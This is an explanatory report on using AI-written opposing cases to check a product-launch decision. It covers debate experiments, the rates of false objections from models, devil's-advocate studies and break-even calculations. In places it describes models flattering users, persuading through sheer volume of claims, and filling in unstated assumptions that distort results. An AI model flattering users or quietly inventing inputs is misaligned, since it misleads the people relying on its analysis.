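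*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested 68 judges with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19, half mainstream and half sceptical. The claims they assessed included one that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten little-known developments, such as mirror life, and its judges were non-experts and several AI models. In both studies the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time. The table shows the judges' accuracy before and after they heard the arguments.

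| Study | Judges | Advisers | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | People | GPT-4o | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 84.4% → 76.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.8% → 90.4% | Not tested |

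Human judges improved after a debate in both studies, but not after a consultancy. The 16-point gain in the newer study probably overstates the benefit of debate, because those judges started ten points below the ones who heard a single consultant. The two groups ended about nine points apart. The results for AI judges are mixed, and Claude Sonnet 4's drop after debate could be due to chance. The finance director therefore seems better off reading both cases herself than asking another model which one wins.

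If she shows the cases to colleagues, she should collect their answers before they discuss them. When Carro and colleagues combined the separate judgments within small groups and gave more weight to confident answers, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In groups that discussed the debate, the discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% beforehand and 62.2% afterward.

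Rahman and colleagues also measured something close to the likelihood ratio. When a lone consultant argued against a judge's first answer, 74.7% of the judges who had been wrong switched to the right answer, and 50.7% of those who had been right switched to the wrong one, a ratio of about 1.5. If the finance director reacted as those judges did, changing her mind after reading the opposing case should lower the chance that "launch" is right from 70% to only about 61%.

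A critic doesn't help every judge, even when the judge can see the whole problem. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model answered a programming problem or logic puzzle and defended its answer. A critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The score averaged how well the judge recognised correct answers and how well it recognised wrong ones. Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two.

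In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic claimed. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. This was because it tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a busy reader could easily make the same mistake with an opposing case.

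Elasky and colleagues found that, in the pairings where the critic helped, judges reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether they read the whole debate or only the opening statements. So the finance director can probably stop after one case for each side and use the time saved for checking.

### Missing evidence and untraceable errors

Debate has worked best when the debaters could read something the judge couldn't. In the story experiments, a debater could quote the sentence that settled the question, so the judge no longer had to decide who sounded more trustworthy. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from finding evidence rather than from better reasoning.

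The finance director wrote the brief, so she already knows any fact that either case quotes from it. An opposing case can still point out a consequence she has missed or name a fact she could look up. For example, a suggestion to check how many pilot customers already bought the one-off version is more useful than another paragraph about uncertainty. She could also let the sessions search the company's files, as long as both have the same files and she opens every document they quote.

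An argument can also contain an error that nobody can find. Michael and colleagues discuss this problem using debates about physics between people, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran in 2020. If it is easy to write a long, flawed argument that looks just like a sound one, the judge may be unable to tell which debater is right.

Suppose the opposing case estimates revenue by multiplying 20 figures, from the number of households in the region to the share who open a marketing email. If each figure is 3% too low, the result is 46% too low, although no single figure looks wrong. The session arguing for launching might object that the total is implausible but be unable to find the error. The 400-word limit makes such arguments harder to write. If one appears anyway, she should mark it "cannot tell" and ask for a version that depends on two or three figures she can check.

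### Persuasive cases and accurate ones

Newer models are so persuasive that a reader's impression of an argument is a poor guide to its accuracy. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated a UK policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a persuader and rated it again. AI systems moved the ratings 4.6 points further than elite human debaters did. The debaters included four world champions, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

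The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. An AI limited to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People's sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

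These were political conversations, and a pattern across 13 averages doesn't prove that extra claims cause the persuasion. The finding still supports giving both cases the same word limit, and perhaps limiting each to five claims. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, but that later decline doesn't help someone who has to decide this week.

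### Objections invented on request

Measurements of how often models raise false objections vary widely, partly because some researchers report the share of sound work that models object to and others report the share of objections that are false.

*On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) gave a model 112 correct diagrams of arguments, and the model objected to the structure of 11. Its verdict changed between three identical requests for 6.2% of the diagrams. One recurring mistake was treating a premise that blocks an argument as one that supports it. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), different models called between zero and 47% of correct database queries defective. However, there were only 15 queries, and the models are now old.

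In *PatRe*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had ten mostly small models write official responses to patent applications. On average, the human examiner had also cited only 39% to 58% of the legal grounds that a model cited. Some of the rest may have been reasonable, since examiners don't list every possible ground.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, ran 12 reviewing systems on recent scientific papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. On unaltered copies, under 10% of most systems' objections were clearly false. Single models with very long, detailed instructions did worse on the machine-learning papers, where 11.5% to 22.7% of their objections were clearly false. Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable than general ones. Among the leading systems, 30% of the mathematical objections were false on the astrophysics papers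 and 67% on the machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of general objections. Other AI models made most of the judgments about which objections were false, so the percentages are approximate. If the opposing case claims that the discounting is wrong, the finance director should redo the calculation before she worries about the objection.

Demanding a tougher review may produce more false objections. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) concludes that extra instructions made models "more skeptical overall, not more selective". The models caught more citations that didn't support the claim attached to them, but their false alarm rates also rose by 1.0 to 24.7 percentage points.

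False-alarm figures can also be too high, because a model may find a real problem that nobody had recorded. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) re-examined 100 machine objections to scientific papers that matched nothing on the reference list, and classed 67 as valid or plausible. The researchers were judging their own system, which may have made them generous. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reviewed 25 apparent false alarms about factual errors and confirmed none as false alarms. In 22 cases the model had found a different, real error. An unfamiliar objection therefore deserves a check before anyone dismisses it.

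The usual reply to invented objections is that separate verification will filter them out. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) is a field report on this approach. Over 31 days, AI systems proposed about 171 software defects, and reviewers instructed to disprove them rejected about 79%. Software maintainers later accepted some of the rest, so the filter was useful.

However, the reviewers were sometimes unanimously wrong. Ten of them agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a security hole, but a single practical test showed that it didn't. They also unanimously rejected another flaw, which Agarwal revived and which was later listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Verification works best when it relies on something other than another model's opinion.

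Skepthical, the reviewing system that Zubeldia and colleagues built, follows this principle by running calculations in code and reading the cited papers. Only 2.8% of its objections to the astrophysics papers and 4.0% of those to the machine-learning papers were clearly false. The comparison favours Skepthical somewhat, because its own mathematics checker also decided whether mathematical objections were false.

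The finance director can use a spreadsheet to test an objection to the arithmetic, and sales records to test one about existing customers. No check available today can settle the objection that later customers will cost more to win, but she can treat it as a doubt about an input and use the fragility test to see how much it matters.

### Grading the two cases

She can list the claims in each case and mark them "holds", "fails" or "cannot tell", rather than deciding which case is better written. She can then cross out the claims that fail and those that wouldn't change the decision even if true. "Each customer loses money in the first year" holds, but the calculation already includes it, so it adds nothing to the case against launching.

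She should then look for the fact on which the two sides differ. Both cases may use the same $3.6 million, $1,000 cost of winning a customer and 80% retention, but differ on whether every subscriber brings in new money, as the case for launching assumes. That reduces 800 words of argument to one question, which she can answer from the company's sales records.

Suppose the records show that ten of the 50 pilot customers stopped buying the one-off version when they subscribed, and that the company had been making a margin of $200 a year on each of them. If one subscriber in five does the same after the launch, the average margin per subscriber falls from $600 to $560 a year. Given the other figures in the brief, keeping the money would then be the better option. If the company had been making only $100 a year on each of those customers, the average would be $580 and launching would still be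 better, although the objection would have sounded just as serious.

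## Do people decide better after reading the opposing case?

Considering the case against a choice tends to make people's confidence more realistic, but the evidence that it makes their choices more accurate is weaker. The finance director could read a good 400-word case against launching and still make the same decision she would have made without it.

An opposing case can affect accuracy (how often people reach the right answer), confidence (how sure they feel) and *reliance* (how often they follow the AI). *Over-reliance* means following a wrong recommendation, and *under-reliance* means rejecting a correct one. Reading the opposing case might lead the finance director to reject a bad launch that the AI recommended, but it might also lead the director to reject a good one.

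### Arguing against one's own answer

The classic experiments tested people working without AI. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 73 volunteers two-choice general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten questions, the volunteers chose an answer and estimated the probability that it was right. For another ten, they first wrote every reason they could find for and against each answer.

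In a second experiment, 200 volunteers chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one against it, or one of each. The table compares each group's results on ordinary questions with its results on questions that required reasons.

| Task | People analysed | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reason for and against both answers | 68 | 62.9% → 66.9% | 72.0% → 69.7% |
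| One reason supporting the chosen answer | 66 | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% |
| One reason contradicting the chosen answer | 55 | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% |
| One reason of each kind | 68 | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% |

Listing every reason cut the gap between confidence and accuracy from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8. Confidence fell and accuracy rose, but only the fall in confidence was statistically significant. In the second experiment, only the people who wrote a contradicting reason became significantly better *calibrated*, meaning the probabilities they gave came closer to how often they were right. Writing a supporting reason made no difference, presumably because people think of supporting reasons anyway.

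Oddly, writing one reason of each kind didn't clearly help. Koriat and colleagues noticed that the contradicting reasons in this group often just qualified the supporting ones, and suspected that even one supporting reason may bring the bias back. This modestly supports reading the case against launching, and noting which points need checking, before opening the case for launching.

The volunteers also gave their own objections very little weight. Their confidence rose with the strength of the first reason they listed for their answer (a correlation of 0.66) but was unrelated to the strength of the first reason against it (-0.02). The finance director might likewise agree that an objection is serious but not adjust for it. She can guard against this by calculating how much each objection would change the launch's value, as she did when she recalculated it with a $560 margin.

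Giving people a specific task seems to reduce bias more than asking them to be objective. *Considering the opposite a corrective strategy for social judgement* (Lord, Preston and Lepper, 1984) reports two experiments with 150 people on how people take in new evidence on social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Asking people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than asking them to be fair and unbiased.

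Koriat and colleagues describe a similar result for hindsight bias, the tendency to feel afterwards that an outcome was obvious all along. Warning people about the bias or urging them to work harder didn't reduce it, but having them write a short explanation of an event that had not happened reduced it greatly.

Telling a product team to be objective about a launch therefore probably won't help. The team would do better to ask, "If the pilot had kept only 30 of its 50 customers, would we have dismissed it as too small to tell us anything?" If so, they should be equally cautious about the actual result, in which 40 customers stayed.

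The hindsight result also lends some support to the *premortem*, an exercise that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, in which people imagine that a plan has failed. Both exercises ask people to explain an outcome they don't expect. The support is indirect, because people who become less sure that they could have predicted past events may not get better at spotting what will go wrong with a future launch.

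Considering the opposite can also help people estimate a single number. An *anchor* is a figure that pulls later estimates towards it, and the 80% retention rate in the brief could easily become one. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that experts who listed arguments against an anchor were less swayed by it. In a second study, the effects of the anchor and of the exercise added together, which suggests that the exercise offsets an anchor's pull without removing it. Before giving its own estimate, the product team could list reasons why 80% might be too high and reasons why it might be too low. Listing only reasons why it might be too high may push the estimate down.

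### Objections from somebody else

In most of these experiments, people had to find objections themselves, whereas the finance director gets a finished list from a model. Finding her own would make her search what she knows, including facts missing from the brief, such as that a supplier is about to raise prices. She also can't dismiss her own objection as something the model made up at her request.

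However, people can be bad at arguing against themselves. In the second experiment by Koriat and colleagues, 11 of the 66 volunteers who had to contradict their own answers wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. A model doesn't have this difficulty, so it makes sense for the finance director to write down two or three objections of her own before reading the model's. It is unclear how much she would lose by skipping the first step, since none of these experiments compared writing objections with reading them on the same decision.

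Experiments on groups come closer to her situation, because people hear the objections from someone else. In many of them, one member is instructed to act as *devil's advocate* and argue against the group's preferred option. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, which found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who weren't.

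Sincere dissent appears to work better still. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case and learned that two others agreed with her that it should be low. In some groups, a third person argued for high compensation, and participants believed either that this person meant it or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Both versions used the same script, so any difference between them had to come from what participants believed about the speaker.

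Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison of devil's advocates with sincere dissenters, the devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for their original view. Their own experiment measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people proposed. Sincere dissenters were more effective than devil's advocates, whether or not the others knew what the advocate really thought.

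In a study of 201 employees and managers, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found that real disagreement within a group did more than a devil's advocate to counter the group's tendency to seek only information that supports its view.

Genuine disagreement and a devil's advocate can also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2008) had groups of three divide money between two alternatives over several decisions. Groups were less inclined to keep backing a losing option when their members had started with different preferences and the group also used a devil's advocate.

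A model's opposing case is always assigned dissent, and the finance director knows this because she wrote the instruction. If a colleague really would keep the $3.6 million, she should talk to that colleague before consulting a model again. The conversation needs to stay civil, since De Dreu and Weingart also report that the benefit of disagreement breaks down quickly as conflict intensifies.

### When a model supplies the dissent

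Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, hoped that a model could avoid the weaknesses of a human devil's advocate. They argued that it could present "genuine opposing viewpoints" without making any member of the group uncomfortable. The point about discomfort is plausible, but it's harder to see how the viewpoints are genuine, since the model, like a human devil's advocate, argues on instruction.

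Researchers randomly assigned 350 people in 120 groups to different versions of a forecasting task. Each group predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Members first made their own predictions, then saw one from an AI system called RiskComp, discussed the case and predicted again. The majority view became the group's decision.

The researchers deliberately made RiskComp imperfect by removing Black defendants with relatively few previous offences from its training data. In the pool of cases they used for the group task, it was correct for 37.5% of such defendants and 62.5% of the others.

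GPT-3.5 served as devil's advocate in four of the five versions. It objected either to RiskComp's prediction or to the group's majority view, and it either spoke only at the start or joined in throughout. Groups in the fifth version had no advocate.

Only the advocate that argued against RiskComp throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which is probably less than seven percentage points, because a right-or-wrong result has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. If the advocate made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur 4.7% of the time. With four kinds of advocate and several outcomes to compare, one such result isn't very surprising.

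The effect on reliance was even less clear. No devil's advocate significantly changed how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong, though most people would want one to make this less common. Accuracy improved mainly for the kinds of defendant RiskComp had been trained on. Chiang and colleagues suggest that this may be because GPT-3.5 had no information about the training data. An opposing case for the launch could likewise leave out that the pilot customers were unusually loyal to the company if the brief doesn't mention it.

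The groups that made the most accurate decisions rated their own performance lowest, at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 4.42 for groups whose advocate challenged RiskComp only at the start. They also found their teammates' information less useful than groups without an advocate did. The researchers suspect that constant argument made the discussion uncomfortable. Colleagues' enjoyment of the opposing case, or their feeling that it helped, is therefore a poor measure of whether it improved their decisions.

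When Chiang and colleagues compared the four advocates directly, joining in throughout had no significant effect on accuracy, so these results don't clearly favour arguing with the model at length over reading one opposing case. Some groups also stopped listening when the advocate repeated itself ("Let the devil dance by its own", one participant wrote). GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and a newer model would presumably repeat itself less.

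*Beyond Recommender* (2024) found a clearer effect on reliance. It compared an AI that gave recommendations with two that supported decisions less directly, an "analyzer" and a devil's advocate. The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether the AI's performance was high or low. When performance was low, the analyzer reduced both. By contrast, none of the advocates tested by Chiang and colleagues significantly changed how often groups followed RiskComp when it was right.

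If an opposing case makes people less likely to follow both good and bad recommendations, its value depends on how many were good. Suppose 70 of 100 recommendations are right, and people would follow all 100 without an opposing case. If reading one leads them to reject ten of the 30 wrong recommendations and 14 of the 70 right ones, they make four more mistakes than before. They might still be better off if following a wrong recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a right one. Checking the objections should reduce both kinds of mistake.

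Human judges in the debate experiments heard a defence of each answer, and the results on accuracy were more encouraging than those of either of these studies. This is another reason for the finance director to read the matching case for launching before she decides.

Newer research focuses more on how groups behave than on whether they decide correctly. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), junior members of groups worked with a model acting as devil's advocate. One said the model made them feel less alone in disagreeing. Others described its effect on the outcome as subtle, and one wondered whether it was worth the energy if the decision stayed the same. That objection is fair for a routine choice, but a $3.6 million launch probably justifies an hour of reading.

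*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested two ways a model could help a less powerful member who disagreed with a more powerful majority. The model's own counterarguments broadened the discussion and improved the atmosphere. But having it paraphrase the dissenting member's messages to keep them anonymous often left people less satisfied and less comfortable speaking up.

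Suppose a junior analyst doubts the launch and the chief executive loves it. Circulating a model's case against the launch might make it easier for the analyst to speak up, but having a model present the analyst's own doubts could backfire. The benefit to the company would come from what the analyst then says, which may include facts that no model has.

### When nobody objects

Cheng and colleagues studied sycophantic advice, in which a model simply agrees with the user. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight exchanges. The sycophantic version had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". Agreement left people less inclined to repair the conflict and made some more convinced that they were right, as Exame reports.

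This experiment provides evidence about confidence, not accuracy. It compared a flattering model with one that didn't flatter, so it can't show whether reading an opposing case would undo the effect of flattery. It does suggest a risk in going without an opposing case. If the finance director keeps discussing the launch with a model that approves of it, she may become surer without learning anything new about the product.

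### When the exercise becomes a ritual

A company that asks for an opposing case before every decision could become more confident in choices it had already made, because people there can believe they considered the other side even if nobody checked any of the objections. This worry is credible because the devil's advocate prompted people to think of more support for their first view.

Most of the direct evidence links considering opposing arguments to lower confidence. Confidence fell when Koriat and colleagues had people list every reason for and against both answers, and the groups that argued most with GPT-3.5 rated their own performance lowest. But neither experiment involved people who had already staked a budget or a reputation on the answer. The risk that an opposing case will make people more confident is probably highest when they have effectively already decided and the case contains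 something easy to rebut. For example, someone might answer "Each customer loses money in the first year" in ten seconds and feel they have won the argument, without knowing how many subscribers already buy the one-off version.

One proposed remedy is for the finance director to write down her own view, and what would change it, before she reads the opposing case. Ideally she would do this before asking for a recommendation at all. Her note could be short:

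> I would launch, and I think there is a 70% chance this is right. I would keep the money instead if sales records showed that the average margin per subscriber, after lost one-off sales, was $560 or less. Losses on customers who leave in the first year would not change my mind.

Exame suggests asking the model what evidence would be needed to support or reject a decision. This is useful, but she should answer the question herself before seeing the objections. Otherwise, she may choose conditions she already knows the launch will meet.

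There is little evidence that writing things down first helps. Koriat and colleagues asked another 44 people to give a reason for each answer before choosing one, and this didn't improve calibration, perhaps because people had already chosen silently. In the experiment with RiskComp, everyone recorded a prediction before the discussion, including the groups without an advocate, so we can't tell whether recording it helped. Writing "I would launch" might even make the finance director more attached to launching. The condition for changing her mind is the part of the note most likely to help, because it specifies a fact she can check.

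A related approach starts from the user's own thinking. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) describes a system in which the person and the AI each state a view and then discuss where they differ. It also explores a model that works with the user's own reasoning, so that the user doesn't have to make sense of an independent opinion. After reading the opposing case, the finance director could try something similar by pasting her note and the objections into another new session and asking which objections are relevant to her conditions. The note should stay out of the session in which the AI writes the opposing case.

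If the sales records then show a margin of $560 and she still wants to launch, she will have to explain what was wrong with the condition she wrote down.

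## At what growth, retention or delay does the decision reverse?

With the figures in the brief, launching leaves the company about $337,000 better off than keeping the money. That lead disappears if retention falls from 80% to about 78.5%, if growth in new customers falls from 20% a year to 10%, or if the launch slips by about 11 months after the company has paid for it. Smaller changes to all three at once can also reverse the decision.

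### What the launch is worth

A customer brings in $600 on joining. A year later 80% of customers are still there to bring in another $600. Discounted at 10%, that second payment adds 600 × 0.8/1.1, or about $436 per original customer. Each later payment is 0.8/1.1 times the one before. A series that shrinks by a constant factor adds up to its first term divided by one minus that factor. If r is retention, a customer is therefore worth:

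> 600 / (1 − r/1.1) = 600 × 1.1 / (1.1 − r)

At r = 0.80 this comes to 660/0.30, or $2,200. Winning the customer costs $1,000, which leaves $1,200.

The second and third groups of customers arrive later, so their value needs discounting too. If new customers grow at a rate g, each group is 1 + g times as large as the last, but a year's wait divides its value by 1.1. Each group is therefore worth x = (1 + g)/1.1 times as much as the one before, and the three groups together are worth as much as this many customers joining today:

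> 1,000 × (1 + x + x²)

With g at 20%, x is about 1.091 and the total is about 3,281. Multiplying the total by $1,200 gives about $3,937,000, and subtracting the $3.6 million launch cost leaves a net value of about +$337,000. This margin is thin, at less than a tenth of the launch cost.

### Solving for the reversal points

The finance director finds each reversal point by holding the other inputs fixed and setting the net value to zero. For retention, the equivalent of 3,281 customers has to cover $3.6 million, so each must contribute $1,097 after the cost of winning them, or $2,097 before it. Setting 660/(1.1 − r) equal to 2,097 gives a retention rate of about 78.5%.

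The growth threshold is simpler to calculate. At $1,200 each, the company needs the equivalent of 3,000 customers, so 1 + x + x² must equal 3. This is true when x is 1, meaning growth exactly offsets the 10% discount rate.

The decision reverses if all the customers arrive more than about 11 months late. This assumes that the company still pays the $3.6 million now, and that the customers' margins and the cost of winning them are delayed equally. Discounting at 10% a year over that time reduces the customers' $3,937,000 value to $3.6 million. The table adds the other inputs, each changed on its own.

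| Input | Base case | Reversal point |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | 80% | 78.5% |
| Growth in new customers | 20% a year | 10% a year |
| Delay, with the launch cost paid now | None | 11 months |
| Yearly margin per customer | $600 | $572 |
| Cost of winning a customer | $1,000 | $1,103 |
| Customers at launch | 1,000 | 914 |
| Cost of launching | $3.6 million | $3.94 million |
| Discount rate | 10% | 11.7% |

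Lost one-off sales reversed the decision when they cut the average margin to $560 but not when they cut it to $580, because the margin's reversal point lies between those two figures.

The decision reverses with a smaller proportional change in retention than in any other input in the table, because the percentage fall grows at each step of the calculation. When retention falls from 80% to 79%, a customer's value falls by 3.2%, from $2,200 to $2,129. The $1,000 cost of winning the customer stays the same, so the remainder falls by 5.9%, to $1,129. The $3.6 million also stays the same, so the launch's net value falls by 69%, to about $104,000.

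One more point of retention also adds more to a customer's value when retention is already high. It adds about $19 at 50%, $76 at 80% and $174 at 90%, because 1.1 − r gets smaller as r rises. A business with loyal customers therefore needs a more precise retention figure than one whose customers leave quickly.

Finding a switching value (the Treasury's term) is also known as breakeven analysis among accountants, inverse analysis among engineers and goal-seeking in Excel, according to Grossman and Hsu (2026) in *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis*.

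The medical version is known as threshold analysis. In Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), a doctor can withhold treatment, treat at once or order a test first. The paper derives two probabilities of disease from the benefits and risks of the treatment and the reliability and risks of the test. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower probability, treat without testing above the higher one, and test first between them. The doctor therefore needs to know only which of the three ranges the probability of disease falls in. Similarly, the finance director doesn't need an exact retention rate if she can establish that it is above 78.5%.

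### Inputs that nobody chose

The table contains only inputs that somebody thought to list. A calculation can also depend on a value that a model filled in without being asked. In *The model won't question your premise*, software developer Leth (2026) describes finding this when he used AI to help test a food journal app, which tries to identify the food causing a person's symptoms. He tested the app on invented diaries in which one food was known to cause the symptoms, and over six rounds he tuned it and measured how often it found that food.

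In every round, the culprit food made the imaginary person ill about half the times they ate it. The model had picked that figure, not Leth, and later sessions kept it because it was already in the code. Someone with such a severe reaction would have little need for an app. When Leth lowered the figure to suit a person with a milder reaction, the earlier results no longer held, and the app that had looked dependable became "close to useless". This is one developer's account, but the same thing could easily happen in a financial calculation.

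The most dangerous hidden input in the launch is probably the length of the forecast. The brief doesn't say when the product will close, so the formula counts payments for as long as customers stay, but a model building a spreadsheet has to stop at some year. With five yearly columns, starting at launch, the net value is about −$1.79 million. With ten it is about −$95,000, and with 11 it is positive again, at about $23,000. A model could therefore recommend keeping the money simply because it chose a ten-year forecast, even if every formula was correct and every figure was copied accurately from the brief.

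The finance director can ask for these choices directly:

> List every number and assumption your calculation uses, including the forecast length and the timing of payments. For each one, say whether it comes from the brief or whether you chose it.

The list may be incomplete, so she should also look for constants in the spreadsheet that don't match anything in the brief. Leth's method is to ask what would have to be true for an approach to be right. Here, subscribers would have to bring in new money, keep leaving at the same rate every year, and have a product to subscribe to for more than a decade. If the company plans to replace the product after six years, she should correct the brief and start both tests again. The rest of the example assumes that the product has no planned end.

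### How far could each input move?

A reversal point matters only if the input could plausibly reach it. Many people check this by moving every input up and down by 10%, which treats a well-documented figure and a guess as equally reliable. This method also can't test a delay when the base case assumes none, because changing zero by 10% leaves it at zero.

The company's records are a better guide. Suppose the 80% comes from the pilot, in which 40 of 50 customers stayed. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 67% to 89%. If one more customer had left, the rate would have been 78%, and the launch would have had a net value of −$114,000. With records for 5,000 similar customers, the interval would be about 78.9% to 81.1%, entirely above the reversal point. These intervals allow only for chance, so they would still be misleading if the pilot had attracted unusually loyal customers.

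For the other inputs, suppose that the number of new customers grew 8% to 31% a year after the company's earlier launches, that those launches ran up to seven months late, and that past campaigns cost $950 to $1,080 per customer. The table compares these ranges with the uniform 10%. It changes one input at a time and lists the worse end of each range first.

| Input | Range from records | Net value | Range at ±10% | Net value |
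|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 67% to 89% | −$1.85 million to +$3.43 million | 72% to 88% | −$1.18 million to +$2.96 million |
| Growth | 8% to 31% | −$65,000 to +$731,000 | 18% to 22% | +$268,000 to +$407,000 |
| Cost of winning a customer | $1,080 to $950 | +$75,000 to +$501,000 | $1,100 to $900 | +$9,000 to +$665,000 |
| Delay | 7 months to none | +$124,000 to +$337,000 | None | +$337,000 |

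Growth as slow as the worst in the company's records would reverse the decision, but the uniform range hides this. It also makes the cost of winning a customer look more important than growth, even though the company knows that cost fairly well.

A *tornado chart* shows these results as horizontal bars, one for each input, with the longest at the top. The bars usually extend from the base case of +$337,000. The finance director should add a vertical line at zero, because an input can change the decision only if its bar crosses that line, however long the bar is.

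### Changing several inputs at once

Suppose the launch goes slightly worse than planned, with retention at 79%, growth at 17% and customers arriving three months late. No single change or pair of changes reverses the decision, but all three together do.

| Retention | Growth | Delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | None | +$337,000 |
| 79% | 20% | None | +$104,000 |
| 80% | 17% | None | +$234,000 |
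| 80% | 20% | 3 months | +$244,000 |
| 79% | 17% | None | +$7,000 |
| 79% | 20% | 3 months | +$17,000 |
| 80% | 17% | 3 months | +$144,000 |
| 79% | 17% | 3 months | −$78,000 |

The three positive results from testing one input at a time don't show that the decision is safe, because each relies on the same $337,000 cushion, which the company can use up only once. Changing one input also shifts the reversal points of the others. With 17% growth and a three-month delay, the reversal point for retention rises from 78.5% to 79.4%, so a rate of 79% is no longer enough.

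Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, describe one-at-a-time testing as the most popular kind of sensitivity analysis in the literature and offer a geometric proof that it is inefficient. Suppose growth, retention and delay are the three dimensions of a cube, with the base case at its centre. Changing one input at a time moves from the centre towards the middle of a face, never towards a corner, where all three inputs are far from their base values. All the tested points lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube.

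With three inputs the ball fills about 52% of the cube, but with ten it fills only 0.25%. Saltelli writes in a short summary of the work that one-at-a-time testing therefore leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. He compares this to "total blindness" about how a model behaves when its inputs move freely.

Saltelli's criticism is too harsh for a calculation this simple. Higher retention, faster growth and a shorter delay always make the launch more valuable, so the worst plausible combination has every input at its worse end, and she can test that combination directly. The inputs also interact very little. The three separate losses add up to $429,000, while the joint loss is $415,000, so adding the separate losses would have given her the warning. The criticism applies more strongly to models in which one input can reverse the direction of another's effect.

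Official guidance was already recommending joint changes in January 2009. Slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2010) quote the recommendation to explore how impacts respond to changes in key parameters "and how they interact". In the same slides, the JRC complains that most of the analyses it encounters still change one input at a time.

A *two-way table* is the easiest way to see the combined effect of two inputs. Each cell in this one gives the launch's net value in thousands of dollars, assuming no delay.

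| Growth | 78% retention | 79% retention | 80% retention | 81% retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −413 | −213 | 0 | +228 |
| 15% | −265 | −57 | +166 | +404 |
| 20% | −114 | +104 | +337 | +586 |
| 25% | +42 | +270 | +513 | +773 |

In the table, the retention rate needed to justify launching, rather than keeping the money, falls as growth rises. At 25% growth, launching is still the better choice with 78% retention, but at 15% growth even 79% is too low. The table holds every other input fixed, so it doesn't show how a delay would combine with changes in growth and retention. She could make a second copy in which customers arrive three months late.

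### How likely is the decision to change?

Testing growth, retention and delay at the worst values in their ranges shows whether the decision can reverse. With ranges this wide it almost always can, so the finance director also needs to know how likely the bad combinations are.

*Monte Carlo simulation* is one way to estimate the chance that launching would turn out worse than keeping the money. The spreadsheet draws a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the net value, and repeats this several thousand times. The share of negative results is the estimate. The draws should reflect any connection between inputs. For example, if the company can speed up growth only by offering discounts that attract less loyal customers, high growth should usually come with lower retention.

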